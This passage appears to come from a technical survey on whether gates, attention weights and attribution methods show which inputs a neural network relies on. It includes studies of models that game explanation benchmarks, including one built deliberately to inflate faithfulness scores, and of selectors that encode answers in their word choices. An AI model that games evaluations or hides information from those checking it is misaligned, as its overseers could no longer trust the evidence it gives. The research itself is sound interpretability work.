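Deleting the text instead of blanking it helps less than we might expect. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell whether a text was complete, contained only the selected words, or contained everything except those words. In the last two cases, the networks also had to recognise which answer the selection belonged to. They were right 85% to 94% of the time on film reviews and 92% to almost 100% on a set of yes/no questions, depending on the selection method.

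Hsia and colleagues showed that a model could get good faithfulness scores without a better explanation. They left the model's answers to complete texts alone but changed its confidence whenever it received a cut text. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based selections from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly selected words from 0.01 to 0.65. Because they built this behavior in deliberately, the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it, but it does show that a network can react to the mere fact that text is missing.

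### Testing the remedies

Setting a gate to exactly zero prevents the model from scaling a reduced input back up, but it doesn't prevent the other kinds of leak. Exact zeros may even make it easier for the model to encode information in the pattern of gates, since a pattern of zeros and ones is clearer than a pattern of values between 0.2 and 0.6.

Applying the gates to raw words or sentences stops information about other sentences from passing through an open gate. This requires the predictor to do its own encoding of the selected text, without reusing any vectors that the selector computed from the full story. Lei and colleagues' model meets this condition, as do Chen and colleagues' models with separate copies of BERT. But the selector still has to read the full story to choose, so its choice can encode the answer.

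Training the predictor on random masks, as REAL-X does, makes such codes much harder to use. The predictor then receives "John went to the garden" alone both in stories where John has the football and in stories where Mary has it, so the missing sentences are not evidence that John has it. Suppose the predictor gives "garden" a probability of 0.4 from sentence 3 alone and 0.95 when it also gets sentence 1. Opening the gate on sentence 1 then lowers the answer loss by 0.87 and adds only 0.1 to the penalty at λ = 0.1, so the selector learns to keep sentence 1.

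In tests on artificial data, REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature, while L2X selected it 24% to 62% of the time and INVASE 38% to 47%. On the first of three datasets, however, 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked REAL-X's selections on chest X-rays far above those of the other methods, but this mainly shows that the selections looked sensible.

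The predictor also has to handle many possible masks. A 15-sentence story has 32,768 of them, and only one keeps exactly the two supporting facts. Random masks therefore give the predictor almost no training on the selection we would want it to use, so it has to learn to answer from that selection by training on others.

Random masks also can't show that the selected words led to the answer. For each film review, Hsia and colleagues took a model's decision and selected the ten words in the review most strongly associated with that decision in the training data, using nothing else about the model. EVAL-X still classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly from these ten words and 92.4% from 100 words, compared with 92.5% for the original model with the full text. Hsia and colleagues count this as encoding that the check fails to detect. The words may well be good evidence for the decision, but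 the model made the decision before anyone selected them.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar problem in select-then-predict models, which they call the dominant selector. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it was so short. The selector predicts a negative rating from the word "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same rating. In the football story, the selector could predict "garden" because it is the last place mentioned, then pass on sentences 1 and 3. The selection would match the labels, and a predictor trained on random masks would answer correctly from it, even though the selector had used a shortcut.

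Yu and colleagues train a second predictor to recover the answer from the words the selector leaves out. They train the selector to keep the answer easy to recover from the selected words and hard to recover from the rest. If the selector kept Mary's sentence as a code for "garden", the second predictor could easily find the answer in sentences 1 and 3, so the selector would have to select some of that evidence.

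They tested the second predictor with two selectors. One is from Lei and colleagues. The other first predicts the rating from the full text and then uses that prediction as an extra input when selecting words, which makes a code especially easy to learn. The first two columns below are for full beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, and the last two are for reviews cut down to the part about appearance. All figures are percentages.

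| Selector | Accuracy | Selected words in the right sentences | Accuracy, short reviews | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| With second predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Predicts rating first | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| With second predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The selector that predicts first nearly matched the accuracy of the full text (87.6% and 87.1%), but its selections were much worse, and the words it left out predicted the rating nearly as well as the ones it kept. This fits well with the selector using its choice of words as a code for the rating. Adding the second predictor mostly repaired the selections but slightly lowered accuracy. The rating could still be predicted correctly from the unselected words 73.6% of the time, compared with about 51% with no words, so the selector left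 out a lot of useful evidence. The limit of about eight selected words may explain some of this.

In the football story, the second predictor would not detect that the selection omits sentence 1, a supporting fact. If the selector keeps only John's move to the garden, the unselected text still shows that John has the football and Mary is in the kitchen. Those facts aren't enough to infer the answer, "garden", so the selection passes.

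Ellinson and colleagues replace removed inputs with random values instead of zeros. In the football story, this would mean replacing sentence 1 with a sentence from another story. A removed sentence about John would then sometimes appear as a sentence about Mary, and the predictor could no longer take a blank to mean John. With this change, their method selected the switch in 100% of cases in the typical run, and in more than 99% when the inputs were correlated.

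Using random values as the replacement also limits how well the predictor can recover the real input by scaling it up. The gate mixes the real input with the replacement. At a gate value of 0.09, the predictor receives 9% of the real input plus 91% of the random one, and larger weights magnify both.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that a leak is impossible if the gates are hard and the replacements follow the distribution of the missing values given the selected ones. But they treat the selection as fixed, whereas a selector chooses it after reading the story. Suppose an irrelevant sentence about Mary names the kitchen or the office equally often. When the answer is "garden", the selector could keep the sentence if it names the kitchen and replace it if it names the office. When the answer is "bedroom", it could do the reverse. The kitchen would then appear in 75% of "garden" stories and 25%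 of "bedroom" stories, so the irrelevant sentence would hint at the answer. Such a code is noisy and probably hard to learn, and the experiments by Ellinson and colleagues showed no sign of a leak.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model answers from the full text, then selects some of it, and then checks that it gives the same answer from the selection alone. Because the model has already answered, it doesn't need to hide the answer in the selection. The selected text is then evidence that supports the answer, but the model could also have used the text behind the closed gates.

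### What a closed gate guarantees

A soft gate near 0 guarantees little by itself, because its effect depends on the weights that follow. A hard gate does give a guarantee if it removes the raw text of a sentence and the predictor receives only the remaining text from the selector. The answer can then depend only on that text and on whatever the predictor can detect about the gaps, so changing a removed sentence can't change the answer as long as the gates stay the same. In the football story, if the gates stayed at 0, 0 and 1, the model would still answer "garden" if we replaced "kitchen" with "bathroom" in sentence 2, or John with Mary in sentence 1.

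Changing the story can change the gates, though. If sentence 1 becomes "Mary picked up the football", the selector may close the gate on John's move and open the one on Mary's, which changes the answer to "kitchen". The gate on sentence 1 is closed in both versions, yet that sentence determined both answers. To find out whether the model relies on a removed sentence, we therefore have to change the sentence and rerun both the selector and the predictor.

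## Are gates better evidence of reliance than attention weights?

People often take a high attention weight on a word as a sign that the network used it, which is also how Raiman and Sidor read their gates. Researchers have tested this reading of attention, for example by replacing the learned weights with others to see whether the answer changes. Raiman and Sidor did not run such experiments on their gates. Whether the results also count against reading gates this way depends on how the two mechanisms differ.

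### Weights that have to sum to 1

An attention layer scores every position in a text, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and passes on the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A gate turns its own score into a number between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores. The table applies both to the same made-up scores for the three sentences of the football story.

| Scores | Gates | Attention weights |
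|---|---|---|
| 4, −4, 4 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| −4, −4, −4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

In the first row, the two supporting facts are equally necessary. Both gates are almost fully open and would approach 1 if the scores rose further. The attention weights would stay at 0.5 each, and if the question needed three facts, each would get a weight of 1/3. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a sentence mattered half as much as one with a weight of 1 in another story.

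A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the last two rows have the same attention weights even though every sentence scores high in one and low in the other. Irrelevant sentences also take weight from relevant ones. If a story has two facts and 13 irrelevant sentences that score 3 points lower, each fact gets 38% of the weight and the irrelevant sentences together get 24%.

This constraint seems to affect language models too. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when Qiu and colleagues added sigmoid gates to attention layers, the share of attention on the first token (a word or part of a word) fell from 47% to under 5%. A likely reason is that a layer must put its attention weight somewhere even when no token is useful, whereas a gate can shut off the layer's output. If attention weights measured reliance, the 47% would suggest that the first token mattered about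 as much as all the others combined.

The fixed total also has an advantage, because it prevents a network from shrinking all its attention weights at once. With gates, a network can make them all ten times smaller and compensate with larger input weights.

### Comparing attention with the effect of each word

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention on several classification tasks and on question answering. For question answering, they used the bAbI tasks with one, two and three supporting facts, and CNN news articles in which the model fills in a missing name. An LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The attention layer scores these vectors against a vector for the question, and the model answers from the attention-weighted average of the word vectors. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained an averaging model, which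 replaces the LSTM with a layer that encodes each word separately.

If attention explains the answers, words with higher weights should have larger effects on them. Jain and Wallace measured these effects by the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes as the word's vector changes, and by leave-one-out. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and removing each in turn changes the output by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

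The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure. The accuracy figures are for the LSTM model.

| Task | Accuracy | Gradients, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one fact | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 48% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 62% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| CNN | 64% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

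The LSTM's attention weights agree only weakly with either measure. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because each LSTM vector can contain information from any word in the text, so a weight on the vector for "garden" may also be a weight on other words.

The two-fact model got about half of its answers wrong and the three-fact model more than a third, so their results are weak evidence about attention in a model that reliably finds the facts. But the single-fact model got every answer right, and its correlations were only 0.23.

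Kendall's τ can also be low when attention is highest on the right words, because τ counts every pair of words, including those where neither word matters much. Stories in the two-fact task average 67 words, or 2,211 pairs. If attention and the gradients agreed perfectly on the two most important words but ordered the rest at random, τ would be only about 0.06. This explanation works less well for the single-fact task, where Jain and Wallace give an average length of 8 words. Agreement on the top two would then produce a τ of about 0.46, well above the measured 0.23.

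Jain and Wallace recognise the problem of noise, but reply that gradients and leave-one-out generally agree with each other much better than attention agrees with either, by more than 0.2 on average. But gradients and leave-one-out both measure effects within the same network, so they could agree even about the small effects of unimportant words. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might match the other measures on the most important words.

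The high figures for the averaging model are less impressive than they look, because some agreement between its gradients and attention weights is guaranteed. With the attention weights held fixed, changing a word moves the average in proportion to that word's weight, so the gradient contains the attention weight as a factor. The averaging model was also markedly less accurate at question answering than the LSTM model.

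### Different weights with the same answer

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights while leaving the word vectors alone. In one test, they shuffled the weights at random. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. For question answering, they allowed the answer probabilities to move by at most 0.05 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to none of the same words.

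"Attention is not Explanation" often found very different attention weights that gave almost the same output. It argues that if one set gives the most weight to "waste" in a film review and another to "was", presenting either word as the reason for a negative rating is misleading.

One of their bAbI examples is less convincing. The story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The alternative attention weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternatives in the question-answering examples select another occurrence of the correct word, which here would be the other "garden", so the small change is unsurprising. The switch still matters for identifying which sentence the model used, because one "garden" is in the sentence about John.

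Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation tests convincing but dispute Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. There may be no trained network that would produce the weights they chose. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

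To make the test more realistic, they trained a second network to match the first one's outputs while attending to different words. On film reviews, the second network's F1 score was 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, and the average divergence between the two networks' attention weights was 0.405. Trained networks can therefore make similar predictions with quite different attention weights, although the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search.

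Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights evidently favor words that are informative about a review, but this doesn't show that the original network used those words, because a separate model did the classifying.

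All of these experiments used classification tasks with two possible answers. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tried to train the same kind of second network on the three bAbI tasks and could not get it to attend differently. This makes the claim about alternative weights much weaker for question answering than for film reviews, although one method's failure doesn't prove that no such network exists.

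### Why question answering is different

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured how much accuracy depends on the attention weights. They either kept all the weights equal during training and testing, or trained the model normally and then shuffled the attention weights. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, calculated from the drops they report.

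| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | 48.4 | 27.5 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | 44.4 | 26.1 |
| CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 | 8.6 |
| Film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |

The film-review model performs almost as well without attention, so we would not expect its attention weights to explain much. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that attention made little difference on several classification tasks, and they excluded two of those tasks from their later tests for this reason. The question-answering models perform much worse without attention. They were also much more accurate than Jain and Wallace's models on bAbI questions that require two or three facts, so they are a fairer test of attention that works.

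Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by saying that attention over a single text is a gate. Each score depends only on that text, such as a review, whereas scores in a task with a question depend on both the text and the question. They conclude that attention weights over a single text do not reflect the model's reasoning. By this standard, Raiman and Sidor's word gates, which can't use the question, would be poor explanations, while their fact gates might be good ones.

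Vashishth and colleagues' argument that attention is a gate is weaker than the experiment, because they replace the gate's sigmoid with a softmax, which removes the main difference between the two. The texts alone could also explain why moving the weights does so much more damage on bAbI than on film reviews. Reviews tend to repeat their verdict in many words, while a bAbI answer may depend on a single place name.

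Changing the weights can also have little effect when an LSTM's vectors for different words are nearly alike, as Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*. If two words have the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is almost the same. Mohankumar and colleagues measured this similarity by averaging the cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, far above the level for vectors pointing in random directions.

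They then added a penalty on this similarity to the training loss. On Yelp reviews, the similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 95.4%. People preferred the new model's attention as an explanation in 99% of examples from the single-fact bAbI task. This shows that the new weights are more plausible, but the evidence for faithfulness comes from other tests, in which the new weights ranked the vectors' importance more precisely and agreed better with gradients.

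The weights in a good question-answering model therefore do affect its answers. The only part of Jain and Wallace's criticism that still stands is the doubt about which words the weights refer to. Shuffling shows that the model relies on particular vectors, but the vector at "garden" may also carry the information that John has the football. Wen and colleagues found that attention usually gave the highest weights to the vectors with the most information about the output, though less consistently on question answering. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet connect the weights to the input words.

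### Sparsemax

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, so every position contributes something to the average. Sparsemax is an alternative that can give exact zeros. It picks the set of non-negative weights summing to 1 that is closest to the scores. In practice, this means subtracting the same amount from every score and replacing negative results with 0, with the amount chosen to make the total 1. For scores of 1.2, 0.1 and 1.0 on the football story, the amount is 0.6:

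sparsemax: 0.6, 0, 0.4

softmax: 0.46, 0.15, 0.38

SPECTRA's gates use almost the same calculation, but with a budget of 2 they can give two facts a value of 1 each. Sparsemax weights still have to sum to 1, so a high score for one fact can reduce another's weight. If the scores were 2.0, 0 and 0.9, the weights would be 1, 0 and 0. John's move to the garden would get no weight because the top-scoring fact scored more than 1 point higher.

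Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, asked whether sparse attention makes a model depend on fewer words. They trained LSTMs and transformers on three two-way classification tasks, none of which involved question answering. They used gradients to estimate each word's influence on the output, then measured how evenly that influence was spread. They concluded that sparser attention spreads the influence over more words.

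Their reported correlations contradict their conclusion. The correlation between the sparsity setting and the spread of influence is negative in all six comparisons, from −0.41 to −0.94. Since a higher setting means sparser attention, these results, taken at face value, mean that influence became more concentrated as attention became sparser. Either the signs or the conclusion must be wrong. The researchers also suggest that sparsity may lead networks to mix more words into each vector, but in five of six comparisons the vectors drew on slightly fewer words with sparsemax than with softmax.

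A safer finding is that influence remained widely spread at every level of sparsity, so sparse attention did not reveal a small set of decisive words. Replacing softmax with sparsemax also did not consistently strengthen the correlation between attention weights and word importance, as measured by gradients and leave-one-out. The correlation fell in seven of 12 comparisons and rose in five.

For the LSTM's vectors, the correlation rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. Much of this increase is arithmetic, since a vector with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the average. Sparsemax shows which vectors contributed to the average, but the problem is that we still don't know which words contributed to those vectors.

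Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, asked a different question and reached a more favourable conclusion. They passed a few selected words from each text to a simple classifier that ignores word order, and counted how often it guessed the original model's prediction. With the same number of words, sparsemax attention did better than softmax attention on four of five datasets. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate was 82.9% with sparsemax and 78.7% with softmax.

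They also tested hard gates, using Lei and colleagues' model and Bastings and colleagues' HardKuma model. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the average number of selected words in brackets.

| Selection | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax attention | 93.2 (13) | 83.6 (24) | 82.0 (8) |
| Gates of Lei and colleagues | 91.7 (39) | 84.9 (9) | 76.8 (15) |
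| HardKuma gates | 94.7 (24) | 87.4 (33) | 75.0 (6) |

Neither attention nor gating does better in every case. Treviso and Martins warn that these rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, and each row has a different classifier. For sentence pairs, the gated models also have a different design. So we can't tell from this comparison which kind of selection is better.

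The measure also doesn't test reliance. If a review contains "wonderful", that word helps anyone guess that the model's prediction was positive, whether or not the model used it. Treviso and Martins treat the success rate as a measure of plausibility. They argue separately that sparse attention is more faithful by construction because some words get a weight of exactly 0. But their attention, too, applies to the vectors of a recurrent network, so a word with zero weight can still affect the prediction through the vectors of neighbouring words. Their result is compatible with that of Meister and colleagues, because sparse attention may select words that are useful to a reader without limiting which words influence the model.

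### Sparse attention in language models

In a transformer, every layer contains several attention heads, and each head lets every token read from earlier tokens. This produces an enormous number of links. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed most of them by training existing models further with a hard gate on each link. For a token i reading from a token j, the weight becomes:

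Aᵢⱼ · (softmax weight of j), where Aᵢⱼ is 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) and otherwise 0

Attention already uses the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ to compute its scores. In this design, the softmax makes the links compete, and the gates can then close any number of them. The remaining weights no longer have to sum to 1, so a head can read no input if all its gates close.

Training minimises the expected number of open links while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original level. It pushes harder to close links when the loss is below the target and less hard when the loss is above it, which avoids having to guess a fixed λ. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

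Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads and links that could account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They ranked heads and links by their effect, kept the top ones and froze the rest. To copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across four other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

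These interventions are much better evidence of reliance than a visualization of the attention weights, because they show that the selected components are nearly enough to produce the model's preference. But they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. The links also connect vectors that already combine several tokens, so an open link does not identify a single word as the source. Draye and colleagues warn against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

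Other language models select tokens to save computation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes a model with a small extra component, the indexer, that scores every earlier token for the token the model is currently processing. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is about 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens. The indexer score is:

I = Σ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ·k)

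Here k is a vector for the earlier token, and each qⱼ is one of several vectors for the current token, with its own weight wⱼ. If there are two such vectors, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their products with k are 2 and −1, the negative product counts as 0 and the score is 0.6·2 + 0.4·0 = 1.2.

This is a hard selection, but the indexer learns it by imitating the main attention. At first, the main attention covers every token, and the indexer learns to match its weights, summed over all heads. Once selection begins, the indexer keeps learning to match the attention weights, but only on the tokens it selected. It gets no training signal from the model's errors in predicting text. A high score therefore predicts that the main attention would give a token a lot of weight, so any doubts about what that weight means also apply to the score.

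The model also selects a fixed number of tokens, 2,048. If the text is shorter than that, as the football story is, the model selects every token. If the text is longer, the model selects 2,048 tokens even when the answer depends on five words, so most of the selection may be irrelevant. Draye and colleagues reject this kind of selection as a way to make trained models interpretable, partly because it imposes the same number of links on every token. An unselected token can still affect the answer through the vector of a selected one.

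DeepSeek-AI evaluated this selection by benchmark scores, user preferences and running costs. *AttentionIndex* (2026), which concerns faster ways to find the top-scoring tokens, measures success by the share of the original selection that the faster method recovers. Neither evaluation tests whether the selected tokens explain the model's answer. That test would require changing a selected token and an unselected one, rerunning the model after each change and comparing the effects on its answer.

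### Which objections apply to gates

Hard gates on raw text avoid the main problem with attention, because the answering network reads only the words they select. Jain and Wallace recommend hard selection as a promising alternative to attention. Gates on vectors that already mix sentences, such as those in the dynamic memory network, have the same problem as attention.

Having to sum to 1 is a problem only for attention weights and softmax gates, such as those in DMN+. Sigmoid gates are computed separately for each fact, so they can show that two facts are both needed or that none is.

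Different gate values can also produce the same answer, perhaps more easily than different attention weights can, because gates don't have to sum to a fixed total. Jain and Wallace's search could even expose a shortcut. In the network that names the last place in the football story, it would show that the gate on sentence 1 can take any value without changing the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply would apply too, since a trained component also produces the gates, and a search could set them to values that component would never produce.

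Comparing gates with gradients would be less informative for gates on raw inputs than the same comparison was for attention over an LSTM. Raiman and Sidor's gate multiplies the word's vector, so with the gates held fixed, a word with a gate of 0.9 has nine times the gradient of an otherwise identical word with a gate of 0.1. Gates and gradients would therefore agree to some extent by construction, as attention and gradients did in the averaging model. Leave-one-out would be a better test because it removes the word, and the network then recomputes its gates.

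Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights can also be adapted to gates by training the same network with every gate fixed at 1. If that network answered just as well, the gates would not be necessary for the task. Raiman and Sidor did not train their two-level network this way. In the equivalent test for attention on bAbI, the models of Vashishth and colleagues did much worse with equal weights than with learned ones.

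When attention trained only on answers matches the supporting facts, that can be better evidence of reliance than a match from gates trained on supporting-fact labels.

None of the studies discussed here compares gates and attention as evidence of reliance in the same question-answering model. Treviso and Martins compared them on other tasks. Kumar and colleagues replaced the gated update in their dynamic memory network with a softmax average, but compared only how well the two versions performed. To test which is better evidence, someone would have to change one input sentence at a time in both versions and check whether the gates or the attention weights better predicted which changes affected the answer.

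## How do gates compare with explanation methods applied after training?

Designers have to build gates into a network before they train it. Other methods take a trained network and a single text, and estimate how much each word or sentence contributed to the answer. Some trace the calculation backwards from the answer, while others change the text and run the network again. Both kinds can explain networks that have no gates and check networks that do.

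### Gradients

The gradient, one of the measures that Jain and Wallace compared with attention, shows how quickly the output changes as a word's vector changes. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to turn the gradient into one score per word. The first squares the gradient's entries and adds them up. This score is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that counts against it. The second, gradient × input, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the word's vector before adding, so the score can be positive or negative. With a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) and a word vector of (2, −4), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

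Gradients measure only the effect of small changes, so they miss inputs the model relies on when the output has levelled off. Suppose a story states twice that the football is in the garden, and the network's score for "garden" is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the strengths of the two statements. If both are 1, a small change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0. Leave-one-out also gives 0 for each, because the other statement alone keeps the score at 1.

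Integrated gradients avoid this problem by gradually changing a neutral input, such as all zeros, into the real one. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the input. In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 until both strengths reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each statement gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to the full change in the output.

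The result of integrated gradients depends on the choice of neutral input. On a SQuAD question, De Cao and colleagues found that the method spread importance over the text without a clear pattern. They suspect that a vector of zeros is not neutral for a network that reads word vectors.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons that produced it, one layer at a time, back to the input words. If a neuron adds up its inputs, each input gets a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to its contribution. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they get 0.6 and 0.2.

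An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, so the method needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two. Arras and colleagues compared four rules, and the best one gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

They tested the methods on small LSTMs that had learned to subtract one number in a sequence from another. Each step of the sequence is a pair of entries, one of which is always 0. The other entry is either one of the two numbers in the subtraction, which go in the first position, or a distractor, which goes in the second. Since the answer is the first number minus the second, a good method's scores should rise with the first number, fall with the second and be 0 for the distractors. The table gives averages over 50 networks.

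| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.00 | −1.00 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Relevance, all to the signal | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Relevance, split equally with the gate | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |

Gradient × input does well here almost by construction. A network that has learned to subtract has gradients close to 1 and −1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives back the two numbers with the right signs.

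It did less well on sentences from film reviews. Arras and colleagues removed up to three of the highest-scoring words from each correctly classified sentence and measured how much accuracy fell. On a scale where removing random words scores 0 and leave-one-out scores 100, relevance propagation scored 97, gradient × input 66 and the squared gradient 35. Leave-one-out had an advantage because the test also removes words.

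In networks with input-selection gates, giving all relevance to the signal misses inputs that matter only because they control a gate. Suppose "John picked up the football" matters only because it opens the gate on "John went to the garden". The signal comes from the second sentence, so the first gets no relevance. The subtraction task can't reveal this problem because none of its inputs serves only to control a gate.

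### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the most direct test of whether an answer depends on an input, but in the subtraction task it gave three quarters of the relevance to the distractors. Arras and colleagues suggest that removing an input disrupted the networks because every training example had two relevant numbers. That explains errors on those two numbers better than it explains the distractors' scores. Another likely cause is that they removed an input by replacing its pair with (0, 0), which never appeared in training because every training pair contained a number.

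On the film reviews, deleting words and blanking them gave similar results, so this problem depends on the task. Leave-one-out is also slow, because the network has to run again for every word or sentence. Gradients and relevance propagation need only one forward pass and one backward pass.

### Input reduction and hindsight bias

Input reduction removes words as long as the model's answer stays the same, and the remaining words serve as the explanation. An exact search for the smallest set must consider 2ⁿ combinations for n words, so Feng and colleagues (2018) used beam search, which keeps only a few promising combinations at each step.

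Even an exact search can mislead. De Cao and colleagues applied one to the SQuAD question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The search kept little more than the answer, and removed even the question.

A network that answers by marking words in the passage has little choice when the answer is the only text left. Given the full passage, the network had to choose between Stanford and San Jose State, which it could not do reliably without the question. This is the hindsight bias described earlier for the digit-counting network. The search finds by trial that a word can be removed, but the network didn't have that information when it read the text.

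### Adding gates to a finished network

De Cao and colleagues designed DiffMask to avoid hindsight bias. It adds gates to a finished network without changing the network's weights.

The network first reads the full text, which gives an output y and a vector for every word at every layer. At each layer, a small classifier reads these vectors and votes to keep each word (1) or drop it (0). The gate z is the product of a word's votes up to a chosen layer, so a single vote to drop is enough. The network then reads the text again with each word vector x replaced by:

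x̂ = z·x + (1 − z)·b

The vector b is a learned baseline that replaces dropped words. De Cao and colleagues learn it because a vector of zeros may itself carry information.

If ŷ is the output from the masked text, training solves this problem:

minimise the number of gates that are not 0, subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ m

D measures how far the output has moved, and m is the most it is allowed to move. In practice, the classifiers minimise the number of open gates plus λ·(D − m). Training raises λ when D is above m and lowers it when D is below m. Suppose λ is 20. Dropping "kitchen" from the football story closes one gate, which lowers the total by 1, and if it moves the output by 0.01, the penalty adds back only 0.2. If dropping "garden" moves the output by 2, the penalty adds 40, so that gate stays open.

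During training, the gates are the relaxed binary kind that Bastings and colleagues use, which can be exactly 0. A word's final score is the probability that its gate is not 0.

The classifiers learn from the whole dataset and can use only the vectors the network has computed up to their layer. To drop a word, they have to predict from those vectors that it is unnecessary, whereas input reduction can just try removing it.

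De Cao and colleagues also optimised the gates separately for each text, without this shared training. The gates then behaved much like an exact search. In a version that masks the network's internal vectors, they dropped every vector at every layer, because the learned baseline b was no longer shared across many texts and could adapt to that one text to produce the right output by itself.

### The digit-counting test

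To test DiffMask, De Cao and colleagues needed to know which inputs a network actually relied on, so they used one that counts digits. It receives a row of up to ten digits and two digits, such as 8 and 1, whose counts in the row it compares. The first layer combines each digit in the row with the two being compared and produces a vector of two numbers. A GRU then reads these vectors in order.

The first layer handles one digit at a time, so it can't count. A plot of its vectors showed that it separates the two digits being compared from the rest. The GRU must therefore do the counting, and De Cao and colleagues conclude that the correct explanation gives equal importance to every vector that represents either of those two digits. If the row is 8 3 1 8 5 and the digits being compared are 8 and 1, the two 8s and the 1 should each get a third of the importance.

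They used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the distance from this truth. A search that keeps one 8 in this row would have a divergence of about 0.32. The table gives the average divergences over the test set.

| Method | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|
| Exact search for the smallest set | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Adding noise, method of Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Adding noise, method of Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
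| DiffMask | 0.00 |

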